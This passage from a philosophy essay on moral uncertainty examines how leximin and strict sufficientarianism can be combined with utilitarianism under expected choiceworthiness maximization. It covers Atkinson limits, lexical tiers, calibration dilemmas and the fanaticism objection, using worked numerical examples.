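| About 1.83 to 3.33 | C, B, A, D |
| Above about 3.33 | B, C, A, D |

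B overtakes A at about 1.83, and above 3.33 the ranking is the same as leximin's.

This works for any two distributions that leximin ranks strictly. Suppose leximin ranks x above y. With each distribution's levels sorted from lowest to highest, let k be the first position at which they differ, so xₖ > yₖ. When r is above 1, each person at level u adds a penalty of u^(1−r)/(r − 1), and a smaller total penalty is better.

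1. The people in the positions before k have the same levels in x and y, so their penalties cancel.
2. The person at position k in y adds a penalty of yₖ^(1−r)/(r − 1), so the remaining penalty in y is at least that large.
3. In x, at most n people remain, all at xₖ or higher, so the remaining penalty is at most n × xₖ^(1−r)/(r − 1).
4. So x has the smaller penalty whenever (xₖ/yₖ)^(r−1) is greater than n, which means whenever r is above 1 + ln n / ln(xₖ/yₖ).

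For B and A, the first levels to differ are 3 and 2, and the formula gives 3.71. That is higher than 1.83 because the proof allows for the worst case, in which everyone else in B is also at 3.

No single r matches leximin on every pair, because, as already proved, no real-valued score can represent leximin. At r = 10, for example, raising one person from 2 to 3 outweighs lowering two people from 40 to 12, but not lowering 9.9 million people from 40 to 12. Even when only two people are lowered, A still ranks higher if the worst-off person rises from 2 by less than about 44 billionths of a unit. A higher r would match leximin in these cases but not in some others.

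*A note on extreme inequality aversion* (Hammond 1975) gave the original version of this limit result. According to *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion* (Bosmans 2006), Hammond proved it for the Atkinson family, and Peter Lambert later used work by Jack Meyer to extend it to all continuous theories that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and separability. Separability means that people who are unaffected by a choice don't influence it. In this wider class, leximin ranks x above y exactly when there is some theory such that it and every theory at least as averse to inequality rank x at least as high as y.

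This result depends heavily on separability. Bosmans shows that without it, the limit is a class of theories that all give priority to the worst-off person but differ about how to break ties between worst-off levels. One of them breaks these ties by total wellbeing and ranks the policies C, B, A, D. So extreme inequality aversion alone doesn't explain why B should rank above C.

Calling r "inequality aversion" is also a bit misleading. For example, (9, 40, 40) is more equal than (10, 10, 100) by the standard Lorenz test, which compares the shares of the total that go to the worst off. The lowest person has 10% of the total in the first and 8% in the second, and the lowest two together have 55% in the first and 17% in the second. At r = 1 the first distribution is better, but at r = 8 the second is, because its worst-off person has one more unit. Bosmans points out that pairs like this exist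 for any two theories in the family. A higher r means more concern for people at low levels, which is what a route to leximin needs anyway.

### The shortfall-weight family

The counterpart for strict sufficientarianism is simpler. Let the score be

S(u) = −k × (total shortfall) + (total wellbeing above the threshold).

At k = 1 this is total wellbeing minus a constant, so it is utilitarianism. The softened sufficientarian view that counts units below the threshold 100 times as much has k = 100. In the running example, the scores are 60 − 8k for A, 4 − 7k for B, 35 − 8k for C and −11k for D. B overtakes C at k = 31 and A at k = 56. Above k = 56 the ranking is B, A, C, D, which is the same ranking that the shortfall view gives with its tie-break.

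In the general proof, if two options have different shortfalls, the one with the smaller shortfall ranks higher once k exceeds the difference in wellbeing above the threshold divided by the difference in shortfall. If their shortfalls are equal, the ranking matches the tie-break for every k. Again, no single k is large enough for every pair, since a shortfall can be arbitrarily small and a benefit above the threshold arbitrarily large.

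### Rankings converge but stakes don't

To use any of these theories in MEC alongside utilitarianism, we need a common unit. A natural way to set one is to choose a reference level m and stipulate that a small benefit to a person at m matters equally on both theories. We then multiply the Atkinson score by m^r, so that a small benefit to a person at level u has a weight of (m/u)^r. This weight is 1 at m. As r rises, it grows without bound for people below m and approaches zero for people above m.

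At r = 10 and m = 10, B leads A by about 2.1 million on the prioritarian theory, while A leads B by 55 on utilitarianism. B then has the higher expected choiceworthiness if the credence in the prioritarian theory is above 55/(55 + 2.1 million), or about 0.000026. If m is 2, B leads by only 0.216 and the credence must be above 0.996. The next table gives the credence at which B overtakes A for other values, with the rest of the credence in utilitarianism.

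| r | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.917 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.948 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.815 | 0.000026 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.136 | 0.0000000000055 |

As r increases without limit, the required credence falls to 0 if m is above 2 and rises to 1 if m is 2 or lower. The threshold is 2 because the worst-off person in A, the option that leximin ranks lower, is at that level. No fixed reference level gives a result in between, but changing m with r could. For instance, lowering m from about 3.48 at r = 10 to about 2.16 at r = 100 keeps the two theories evenly matched on A and B, but the only reason to choose those values is that they produce that result.

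Suppose someone splits their credence, in any proportion, between utilitarianism and the Atkinson theory. In the limit, MEC's ranking of any two options depends on the first wellbeing levels to differ, counting from the bottom. If at least one of these levels is below m, the Atkinson stakes eventually outweigh the utilitarian stakes, and MEC ranks the options by leximin. If both are at or above m, the Atkinson stakes shrink to zero, and MEC ranks the options by total wellbeing. The result is a form of strict sufficientarianism, with leximin for people below the threshold m and total wellbeing as the tie-break. With m = 10 it ranks the policies B, C, A, D, and with m = 2 it ranks them A, C, B, D.

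This is a strange outcome for someone unsure only between utilitarianism and leximin, because neither theory has a threshold. The exact credences also stop mattering. Someone 99% confident in utilitarianism and someone 99% confident in leximin would make the same choices if they picked the same m.

Two candidates for a privileged value of m are the average level of wellbeing and the level at which life becomes barely worth living. Neither has much to do with what matters according to leximin or utilitarianism. The average also changes with the options, and many people would put the other level at zero, where the Atkinson formula breaks down. Rescaling each theory by the variance of its scores would avoid choosing a level of wellbeing, but would require choosing which options to measure the variance over.

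### Other routes to the same ranking

One way to keep the stakes finite is to measure each option by its equally distributed equivalent. This is the level of wellbeing that would be equally as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. At r = 2, it is about 5.5 for A, 6 for B and 6.4 for C, although average wellbeing in A is 27.3. These figures are in units of wellbeing, so we can compare them with utilitarian averages without picking a reference level.

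As r rises, the equally distributed equivalent approaches the level of the worst-off person. B's lead over A therefore approaches 1, while A's lead on average wellbeing is 18.3, so B wins only if the credence in the inequality-averse view is above about 0.95. B's lead over C approaches 0 and is already about 0.000016 at r = 10. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) describes the limit of this family as max-min welfare, which is correct for the values. They converge to maximin, which treats B and C as equally good, even though the rankings converge to leximin. In the limit, any credence in utilitarianism would then put C above B, since C has the higher total.

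Taking the equally distributed equivalent also transforms the scale nonlinearly, which changes how the theory evaluates risks. Two prioritarians who agree about every certain outcome can disagree about lotteries if one averages the original scores and the other averages the equivalents.

A different family reaches leximin by weighting people by their position instead of their level. The worst-off person has a weight of 1, the second worst off β, the third β², and so on, where β is between 0 and 1. Asheim and Zuber (2011), in *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams*, prove that in a version for infinitely many generations, the ranking approaches their version of leximin as β approaches 0. In a three-person version, A scores 2 + 40β + 40β² and B scores 3 + 12β + 12β². B scores higher than A when β is below about 0.035, and the whole ranking matches leximin's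 when β is below about 0.032.

B's lead over A approaches 1 in this family, but that number is no more meaningful than the others. Asheim and Zuber's result holds for any continuous and increasing function we apply to people's wellbeing before weighting it. If we cube the levels, B's lead approaches 27 − 8, or 19. If we leave the levels unchanged and instead fix the weight of the best-off person at 1, the lead grows without limit. So different ways of approaching the leximin ranking can give stakes of 0, 1, 19 or infinity between the same two policies.

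The shortfall-weight family has only two natural units, one on each side of the threshold, because all benefits on the same side have the same weight. If a unit above the threshold matters equally on both theories, B leads A by k − 56 on the weighted theory. B then wins when the credence in that theory is above 55/(k − 1). The required credence falls from the earlier five ninths at k = 100 to about 0.000055 at k = 1,000,000, so with a large enough k, B wins on almost any credence in the weighted theory.

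If a unit below the threshold matters equally instead, we divide the scores by k. As k grows, B's lead of 1 − 56/k approaches 1, and the required credence approaches 55/56, or about 0.98. The scores converge to minus the total shortfall, which is the score on the pure shortfall view, and the exchange rate is one unit of shortfall for one unit of utilitarian wellbeing.

The sufficientarian tie-break disappears from the scores in this limit, but any credence in utilitarianism restores it in the decision. If two options have the same total shortfall, the one with more wellbeing above the threshold also has more total wellbeing, so utilitarianism favours the same option as the tie-break. For example, A and C tie at a shortfall of 8, and utilitarianism ranks A above C. Utilitarianism can't restore leximin's lower tiers in this way, because it ranks C above B.

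So the limiting approach works better for the shortfall view than for leximin, but it still leaves a choice between a unit that makes the view dominate and one that gives it very little influence. Many people will find a required credence of 0.98 much too high for a theory that gives the shortfall absolute priority.

### How much inequality aversion is plausible?

Another response is to use a moderate value of r in MEC and leave out the extreme values and the limit, if that moderate value captures everything plausible about priority for the worst off.

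Economists estimate inequality aversion with surveys. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, cite an average of 2.9 in a sample of students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. These surveys use the "leaky bucket", a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one in which some of the money is lost. A coefficient of 3 means that it is worth taking $8 from someone to give $1 to someone half as rich, and losing the other $7. This is strictly true only for very small transfers.

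How people react to a coefficient depends on how it is presented. A coefficient of 2 allows 75% of a small transfer to be wasted when the donor is twice as rich as the recipient, which may seem like a lot. But anyone who accepts proportional transfers, where the donor loses and the recipient gains the same percentage of what each started with, needs a coefficient of at least 2. When the donor is twice as rich, only half of such a transfer is wasted, which sounds much more reasonable.

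Fleurbaey and Zambrano suggest asking a different question. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same income, and Ben's could rise without limit. How much of Ana's income would it be acceptable to take to make this possible? At any coefficient up to 1, it would be acceptable to take all of it. At a coefficient r above 1, Ana must keep at least a fraction 2^(1/(1−r)) of her income. If two people gain without limit, the 2 becomes a 3, and the same reasoning extends to larger groups.

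| r | Ana keeps, if one other person gains | If two others gain | If a million others gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 71% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 93% | 89% | 22% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 87% |

Values of 0.5 and 1 are common in applied work, but Fleurbaey and Zambrano find them hard to defend because they allow someone to lose everything for the sake of a billionaire. For instance, *Optimal Income Taxes, Transfers and Inequality for an Atkinson-Based Social Welfare Function* (Sattinger 2017) applies the formula to people's utilities and calculates optimal taxes for values from 0 to 0.8, all of which fail the test.

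The last column is the most relevant for leximin. Under leximin, Ana keeps everything, however many others stand to gain. At the levels of inequality aversion that surveys find, she keeps nearly three quarters when one other person stands to gain and almost nothing when a million do. The estimates therefore provide little support for treating leximin as a slight exaggeration of what people already believe, since the two disagree almost completely in large populations.

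These estimates also concern income, so we can't simply use them for wellbeing. If wellbeing is proportional to the square root of income, a coefficient of 3 for income corresponds to r = 5 for wellbeing, because raising the square root of income to the power of −4 is the same as raising income to the power of −2. Axioms can sometimes settle how utility depends on income. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) shows that, under its axioms, a planner with any aversion to inequality of opportunity must use a logarithmic utility function for income. But the strength of that aversion remains a free parameter, so we must still judge how much priority to give.

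### Calibration dilemmas

There may be no moderate value at all. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefánsson (2023) argue that seemingly reasonable judgements about small inequalities commit prioritarians to extreme judgements about large ones. They adapt an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that under expected utility theory, people who turn down small gambles at every level of wealth must also turn down extremely favourable large ones.

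Suppose Ann and Bob are at the same level, and we could raise Bob by 1 unit by lowering Ann by 0.5. A prioritarian might refuse at every starting level. If they refuse when both are at 101, the step from 101 to 102 has less moral value than the half-step from 100.5 to 101. On prioritarianism, benefits never become more valuable at higher levels, so that half-step is worth at most half as much as the whole step from 100 to 101. The step from 101 to 102 is therefore worth less than half as much as the step before it, and the same holds at every level.

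All the steps above 100 together add less than twice the value of the half-step from 99.5 to 100. Lowering Ann from 100 to 99 loses at least that much value. The prioritarian must therefore refuse to lower Ann by even one unit, no matter how much Bob would gain.

The result is similar for judgements much closer to utilitarianism. A prioritarian who always refuses to lower Ann by 0.9 to raise Bob by 1 must also refuse to lower her by 8 for any gain to Bob. If the 0.9 is replaced by 0.99, the 8 becomes 75. Limiting the judgement to people who aren't very well off helps less than one might expect. Someone who refuses to lower one person by 0.75 to raise another by 1, at all levels up to 100, must prefer everyone being at 75 to half the population being at 55 and the other half at 1.67 million.

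The units might seem arbitrary, and intuitions about "0.9 units of wellbeing" may be weak evidence. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore give a version in percentages for theories like Atkinson's, on which only ratios of wellbeing matter. On these theories, if it is wrong to lower Ann's wellbeing by 0.5% to raise Bob's by 1%, even at just one starting level, then it is wrong to lower hers by 2% however much Bob gains.

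Refusing to trade a 0.5% loss for a 1% gain requires an r of about 96. Refusing when the loss is 0.9% requires an r of about 11, and refusing when it is 0.99% requires only about 1.01. At r = 3, the trade is acceptable as long as Ann loses less than about 0.97%. So the moderate-sounding judgement that a small gain doesn't justify a loss half as large to someone equally well off commits a person to a very high r and a view close to leximin. Someone with a coefficient like those in the surveys is almost indifferent to small inequalities.

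Weighting positions instead of levels solves the problem in a two-person society, where a fixed ratio of weights always allows a large enough gain to outweigh a loss, but it doesn't solve it in general. Suppose there are 10,000 people, and that for each pair of neighbouring positions we would sometimes refuse to lower the worse-off person by 0.9 to raise the better-off one by 1. The weight must then fall by at least a tenth from each position to the next. As a result, we must prefer complete equality to lowering half the population by 2 units and raising the other half by about 10²²⁹. In the three-person example, B ranked above A only when β was below 0.035. With thousands of people, a β of 0.9 is already close to leximin in cases like this one.

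The shortfall-weight family avoids the dilemma because its weights change only at the threshold, so it is almost never averse to small inequalities. At k = 100, it is better for two people to be at 3.1 and 5 than for both to be at 4, because the first pair has the smaller total shortfall. For the same reason, 49.1 and 51 is better than 50 each. A sufficientarian who dislikes this could use a curved weighting below the threshold, but then the dilemma returns for people below the threshold.

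Nebel and Stefánsson see three options. We could look for a different kind of theory, accept the extreme conclusions about large stakes, or give up the judgements about small ones. They hope for the first but are pessimistic about it. They think anyone who accepts the extreme conclusions might as well accept leximin, and that giving up the small-stakes judgements would push us towards utilitarianism. If that is right, the theories in the middle of the continuum are less attractive than they look, and someone who wanted to replace leximin with a moderate theory may find that none fits their own judgements.

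### Which theory would the credence be in?

The limiting approach helps people who are unsure how much priority to give the worse off. They can divide their credence among several values of r instead of choosing between no priority and absolute priority. The view with each value of r assigns every option a real number, satisfies expected utility theory and can be used directly in MEC.

But this doesn't prevent extreme theories from dominating. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in r = 2 and 0.1 in r = 10. With m = 10, the theories contribute −33, 1.5 and about 211,000 respectively to B's lead over A, so the least likely theory determines the ranking. With m = 2, the contributions are −33, 0.06 and 0.02, so the prioritarian theories have almost no effect. The reference level is a problem for uncertainty between ordinary prioritarian theories too, but with leximin,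 choosing r carefully can't avoid it.

Followers of leximin also have the more basic objection that none of these theories is leximin. For every finite r, enough small benefits to well-off people can outweigh a large benefit to the worst off, which leximin rules out. A credence of 0.1 in leximin is therefore not a credence of 0.1 in any theory with a finite r, however large.

A partial reply is that a finite r can be good enough in practice. For three people at whole-number levels up to 45, r = 50 ranks every pair of certain outcomes as leximin does, so a follower of leximin who only faced such choices would have no reason to object to its rankings. They could still object to its scores. At r = 50, B's lead over A is about 4 × 10³³ when m = 10 and about 0.04 when m = 2. We can't work out which of these numbers to use from the agreement in rankings, and a larger r would give different numbers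 without changing any of those rankings.

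## Does a small credence in them take over the decision?

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst off, which no finite number for its stakes can represent. If we make its stakes infinite instead, leximin outweighs utilitarianism in MEC however small our credence in it, and so does any version of strict sufficientarianism with a tie-break. Whether we have to accept this depends mostly on which benefits we assume the two theories value equally.

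### The fanaticism objection

A decision rule is fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine what to do. Ross (2006) first raised this problem for moral uncertainty in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, and MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with the case of Doug's Lie. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, on which saving the ten adds 10 to an option's choiceworthiness and the lie subtracts 0.01. He also has a small credence in an absolutist theory on which saving lives is good but lying is always wrong. If "always wrong" means infinitely negative choiceworthiness, his options compare as follows.

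| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Absolutism (credence 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 9.99 | −∞ |
| Don't lie | 0 | 0 |

The expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, so under MEC Doug should let ten people die because of a theory he is 99% sure is false. Lowering his credence in that theory to one in a billion changes nothing, because a billionth of infinity is still infinity. Similarly, someone who has a credence of one in a billion in leximin, and treats B as infinitely better than A on that theory, should choose B under MEC, even though utilitarianism favours A by 55 units.

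Ross considers two replies. The first is to accept the conclusion, however counterintuitive it seems. The second is that the credence is mistaken, because a rational person wouldn't give such a theory more than an infinitesimal credence, which is one above zero but smaller than every positive fraction.

MacAskill and colleagues reject giving absolutism either zero or infinitesimal credence. They point out that, on the usual understanding, a credence of 0 means being certain that no evidence could ever change your mind. But if all of Doug's intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection, he should surely take it more seriously. Infinitesimal credences don't fit standard Bayesian theory, in which credences are real numbers, and they seem overconfident given that Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, were absolutists. An infinitesimal credence in leximin would be at least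 as hard to justify, because leximin follows from a few conditions that many people find attractive.

### When infinite stakes conflict

The problem with accepting MEC's verdict, as Ross's first reply does, is that MEC often gives none. In any real version of Ross's case, Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die, so not lying also has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity. He should also have some credence in theories on which each option is infinitely right. The sum for each option is then undefined, because it contains both plus and minus infinity. The same is true of practically every choice, so MEC almost never recommends anything.

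In the running example, two theories are enough to produce this paralysis. Leximin ranks C above A because the worst-off person is at 3 in C and at 2 in A. The headcount view ranks A above C because one person falls below the threshold in A and two do in C. If both differences are infinite, C's overall lead over A is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Being a thousand times more confident in one theory doesn't help, because multiplying infinity by a positive credence leaves it unchanged.

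Infinite stakes also distort leximin when no other infinite theory is involved. If B and C are both infinitely better than A, they have the same expected choiceworthiness, although leximin ranks B above C. A lottery with a 1% chance of B and a 99% chance of A also has the same expected choiceworthiness as getting B for certain.

One fix is to choose the option with the best chance of an infinite gain, after subtracting its chance of an infinite loss. Baker (2024) objects in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that this rule ignores everything finite. Suppose one option has a tiny chance of an infinite good, an even smaller chance of an infinite evil, and otherwise leads to an enormous amount of suffering. The rule requires choosing it over an option that is certain to bring an astronomical but finite amount of good.

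A more promising patch is to use a number system with better-behaved infinities, such as the surreal numbers. These include an infinite number ω for which ω − ω is 0 and 0.01 × ω is less than ω. A 1% chance of B is now worse than B for certain, and theories with conflicting infinite stakes can cancel out or outweigh one another. This removes the paralysis, provided we know how the theories' infinite stakes compare. But as Baker points out, 0.000001 × ω is still bigger than every finite number, so the theory with infinite stakes still takes over the decision. He thinks the same is true if we replace the infinite numbers with ordered lists.

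### Putting utilitarianism in a tier

MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that fanaticism isn't specific to moral uncertainty. Anyone with some credence in an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers faces the same problem under factual uncertainty, and they expect the best solution there to work for moral theories too. They also make two suggestions specific to moral uncertainty. One is to treat absolutism as an ordinal theory, which ranks options but has no infinite stakes. The other is to keep the stakes and change how we compare the theories.

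In the first table, we assumed that saving a life matters equally on utilitarianism and absolutism. Lying is then infinitely worse on absolutism. We could instead assume that lying is equally bad on both theories. Saving a life then matters infinitely *less* on absolutism, and only breaks ties between options that involve equally many lies. Absolutism ranks Doug's options the same way on both assumptions.

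MacAskill and colleagues represent this by writing choiceworthiness as a pair of numbers, the first of which has lexical priority over the second. Doug then splits his credence in utilitarianism between two versions, one for each assumption.

| Theory | Lie | Don't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism in the lower tier | (0, 9.9) | (0, 0) |
| Utilitarianism in the top tier | (99, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Absolutism | (−1, 10) | (0, 0) |

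We average each entry and compare the results in order, so lying ranks higher if Doug's credence in top-tier utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. If his credence in absolutism is 0.01, a credence of about 0.0001 in top-tier utilitarianism is enough. These figures are for a lie with a disvalue of 0.1 on utilitarianism. With the original disvalue of 0.01, the fraction would be 1/999, so he would need even less credence in top-tier utilitarianism.

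The same method works for leximin. Subtracting A's list from B's gives (1, −28, −28), and utilitarianism puts A ahead by 55.

- If the 55 goes in a lower tier, any credence in leximin makes B better than A, because leximin is then the only theory with anything in the top tier.
- If the 55 goes in the top tier, and a unit there counts equally on both theories, B wins only if the credence in leximin is above 55/56, or about 0.98.
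- If someone is unsure which tier is right, A wins once their credence in top-tier utilitarianism is at least 1/55 of their credence in leximin.

Someone with a credence of 0.1 in leximin and 0.9 in utilitarianism needs a credence of only about 0.002 in the top-tier version for A to win. MacAskill and colleagues think results like this are reasonably intuitive, and this one is.

How the method gets there is less reassuring, because lower-tier utilitarianism has no influence on the choice between A and B. Suppose the credences are 0.001 in leximin, 0.00001 in top-tier utilitarianism and 0.99899 in lower-tier utilitarianism. B wins, since 0.00001 is less than 1/55 of 0.001. So someone who is 99.9% sure of utilitarianism still has to follow leximin here, but would have to follow utilitarianism if their credence in the top-tier version were 0.00002.

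A small credence in utilitarianism can also take over the decision from leximin. B and C tie in leximin's top tier, and utilitarianism puts C ahead by 30. Any credence in top-tier utilitarianism therefore makes C better than B, even for someone who is 99.9999% confident in leximin. Although the method keeps leximin's highest tier from overriding utilitarianism, it lets utilitarianism override leximin's lower tiers. The shortfall view avoids this because utilitarianism always agrees with its tie-break.

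### Which tier is right?

Choosing a tier for utilitarianism means choosing a benefit that matters equally on both theories. If that benefit goes to the worst-off person, utilitarianism belongs in leximin's top tier. If it goes to the second worst off, utilitarianism belongs in the second tier, and so on. Utilitarianism can't go in several tiers at once, because matching leximin on every benefit would give it leximin's priorities, and it would no longer be utilitarianism. With credences of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in leximin, the three choices lead to three different rankings.

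| Person whose benefit matters equally on both theories | Utilitarianism's tier | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Worst off | First | A, C, B, D |
| Second worst off | Second | C, B, A, D |
| Best off | Third | B, C, A, D |

The first ranking is utilitarianism's and the third is leximin's. The second matches neither theory, but it is quite appealing because C has the same lowest level as B and a much higher total. The choice of tier determines which theory prevails, as the choice of reference level did in the limit for the Atkinson family.

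With a million people there would be a million possible tiers for utilitarianism. For choices like the one between A and B, where the worst-off person is at different levels, all that matters is whether utilitarianism is in the top tier. But many policies in a large society leave the worst-off person exactly as they are. Then the result could depend on whether utilitarianism belongs in tier 300,000 or tier 400,000, and it is hard to imagine an argument for either.

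The shortfall view with a tie-break has only two tiers. B beats A by 1 in the first tier and loses by 56 in the second, so these two options require the same credences as under leximin. But the choice of tier is easier to understand, because it depends on whether utilitarians and sufficientarians agree about benefits below the threshold or above it.

Frankfurt complained that egalitarians care about differences between people who already have enough. Someone drawn to sufficientarianism for this reason may agree with utilitarians about how much it matters to help the destitute, but think that they overrate benefits to everyone else. Utilitarianism then goes in the top tier. Crisp's appeal to compassion instead suggests that people below the threshold have a special claim on us that utilitarians underrate, which would put utilitarianism in the lower tier.

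The shortfall view also has a more natural unit for its top tier, since a unit of shortfall is a unit of wellbeing. Leximin's top tier has no fixed unit. If we cube everyone's wellbeing, B's lead in that tier rises from 1 to 19, and top-tier utilitarianism needs about a third (19/55) as much credence as leximin, instead of 1/55.

Tiers also fit badly with the universal scale account of intertheoretic comparisons that MacAskill and colleagues defend. On this account, there is a single scale of choiceworthiness that doesn't depend on any particular theory, and each theory assigns options to places on it. They credit Christian Tarsney with asking how tiers could fit on such a scale, and reply that the discussion of tiers may make sense only on a different view, such as one on which choiceworthiness has several dimensions. Two dimensions might be enough for Doug. Leximin needs one for each person,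 so the structure of choiceworthiness would have to depend on how many people there are, which would be strange for a universal scale.

Perhaps there is no fact about which tier is right. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* allows for theories that are each precise but only imprecisely comparable with one another. One rule it discusses, V-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness on at least one acceptable way of making the comparison precise. The paper sets aside theories with infinite stakes, but we can apply the rule to the three tiers in the last table. A, B and C each come first under one tier, so all three are permissible and only D is ruled out.

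This avoids takeover, since neither theory can force a choice. It also helps very little, because all four theories in the running example already rank D last. Treating the tier as indeterminate seems more honest than assigning it a credence such as 0.002, but anyone choosing between A and B will need another reason.

### Conflicting thresholds

Tiers are more clearly useful when the conflict is between two versions of strict sufficientarianism. Suppose someone is unsure whether the threshold is 10 or 40. With a threshold of 10, the shortfall is 8 under A and 7 under B, so B is better by 1. With a threshold of 40, the shortfall is 38 under A and 93 under B, so A is better by 55. If both views have infinite stakes, MEC cannot rank A and B.

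If both shortfalls go in a shared top tier, and a unit of shortfall counts equally on both views, B wins only if the person is more than 55 times as confident in the lower threshold as in the higher one. We could instead measure each shortfall as a fraction of its threshold. The leads are then 0.1 and 1.375, so B wins if the ratio of confidence is more than 13.75 to 1. Both methods use the sizes of the shortfalls, which we lose if we use infinite values.

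A shared tier is less helpful for theories that rank outcomes by different criteria. To put leximin and the headcount view in one tier, we would have to say how many units for the worst-off person are worth as much as lifting one more person over the threshold, which neither theory specifies.

The 55 here equals utilitarianism's preference for A because nobody is above 40 in A or B, so minimizing the total distance below 40 is the same as maximizing total wellbeing. More generally, if the threshold is above everyone's level in every option, the shortfall view's top tier ranks options as utilitarianism does. If the threshold is below everyone's level in every option, nobody has a shortfall, and the tie-break ranks options by total wellbeing in the lower tier. So utilitarianism placed in the top tier is the shortfall view with a very high threshold, and utilitarianism placed in the lower tier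 is the shortfall view with a very low one.

Anyone unsure about the threshold may therefore have some credence in something close to top-tier utilitarianism. The threshold doesn't have to be very high for this to matter. The shortfall view favours B over A only if the threshold is below 12.5, and at a threshold of 20 it favours A by 15. Someone equally confident in thresholds of 10 and 20 should choose A, whatever they think about utilitarianism. A credence in strict sufficientarianism is then less likely to force a choice as extreme as B, at least for people who acknowledge how little they know about the threshold.

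### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

If fanaticism is a general problem about uncertainty, it might have a general solution. Baker examines the main candidates and argues that none clearly solves the problem for MEC.

The first is to limit how high the stakes can be. We can't do this by insisting that every moral theory has bounded stakes, because some don't. On total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always makes the world better by the same amount, however many happy people already exist. A theory that limited this value would be a different theory, and someone could still have some credence in the original.

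We could apply a bounded function to the theories' scores before averaging, without changing the theories themselves. Baker's example is 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small scores and stays between −100 and 100. Suppose we have a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory that gives two options scores of 10 and 5, and a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory that gives them 5 and 1,000,000. Under ordinary MEC, the second option wins by about 15 to 10. With the bounded function, the first wins by about 10 to 5.

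But the function also hides differences that ought to matter. Suppose someone has credence 0.49 in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 0.51 in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. The first option seems clearly right, but the function turns both differences into roughly 100, so the second option wins.

The results are no better with leximin. Suppose we give A a score of 0 and B an infinite score on leximin, and use total wellbeing for utilitarianism. With Baker's function, B wins if the credence in leximin is above about 0.29. If we raise the limit from 100 to 1,000 and stretch the function to match, the required credence falls to about 0.05, so the limit works as an exchange rate between the two theories. And if C also has an infinite score on leximin, B and C both get the limiting value, which erases the difference between them.

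Baker also objects that people who take moral uncertainty seriously should presumably be unsure whether a bounded function is the right way to deal with it. If they weigh ordinary MEC against the bounded version, the difference between the options under ordinary MEC grows with the fanatical theory's stakes, while the difference under the bounded version hardly changes. The fanaticism problem then recurs when they weigh the two versions.

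One could reply that people should follow the correct decision theory, whether or not they know which one it is. Baker leaves this open. The reply would be awkward for defenders of MEC, who think that what people ought to do depends on their doubts about morality. They would have to deny that it also depends on their doubts about decision theory.

Another possible solution is a form of risk aversion that shrinks small probabilities. On Lara Buchak's theory, for example, a cautious person might treat a probability p as if it were p², so a credence of 0.001 in leximin would count as 0.000001. But that is still more than zero, so it outweighs anything in a lower tier. To keep a small credence from taking over the decision, we would have to round it down to zero.

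The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several problems with ignoring small probabilities. Any cut-off seems arbitrary, small risks that someone keeps ignoring can add up to a big one, and the result can depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. For example, a credence of 0.1 in strict sufficientarianism is well above any sensible cut-off, but if we divide it equally among 1,000 possible thresholds, each version has only 0.0001. Even if we don't divide it, a cut-off can't solve the takeover problem for people who find leximin or sufficientarianism fairly plausible.

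The last candidate lets people ignore whatever they know to be false, even if they have some credence in it. If a stranger promises us astronomical rewards for our wallet, perhaps we know that they are lying. Baker doubts that we know every high-stakes moral theory to be false. Absolutism might be true, for all we know, and the same could be said of leximin.

He also considers versions of ordinary theories that have the same rankings and explanations but much higher stakes. These are hard to rule out because we usually test moral theories by their verdicts and explanations, and the high-stakes version matches the original on both. We also can't know that a theory is false just because its stakes are k times as high as normal. We would also judge a theory with slightly lower stakes to be false, and that theory might be true, so our judgement lacks the margin for error that knowledge requires.

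Baker therefore thinks fanaticism counts heavily against MEC, and he also rejects rescaling theories to give them equal influence. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins attributes the problem to how MEC assigns values to options. He distinguishes how much value a theory assigns to an option from how much we would desire the option, supposing the theory were true. The strength of that desire might be finite even for leximin. But a conscientious person who supposes that leximin is true should presumably want one more unit for the worst off more than anything for anyone else, which would restore the absolute priority.

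### Should we accept fanaticism?

Some philosophers think we should accept fanatical conclusions because the alternatives are worse. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that for any certain gain and any tiny probability, some finite gain is so big that the tiny chance of it is better than the certain gain. He doesn't trust the intuition against this, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million.

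One of his arguments, which comes from Nick Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. Multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again seems better still if the number of lives goes up enough. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each step is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

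Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain. A timid one permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. None of these options is attractive, so critics of MEC need to do more than point out that it is reckless.

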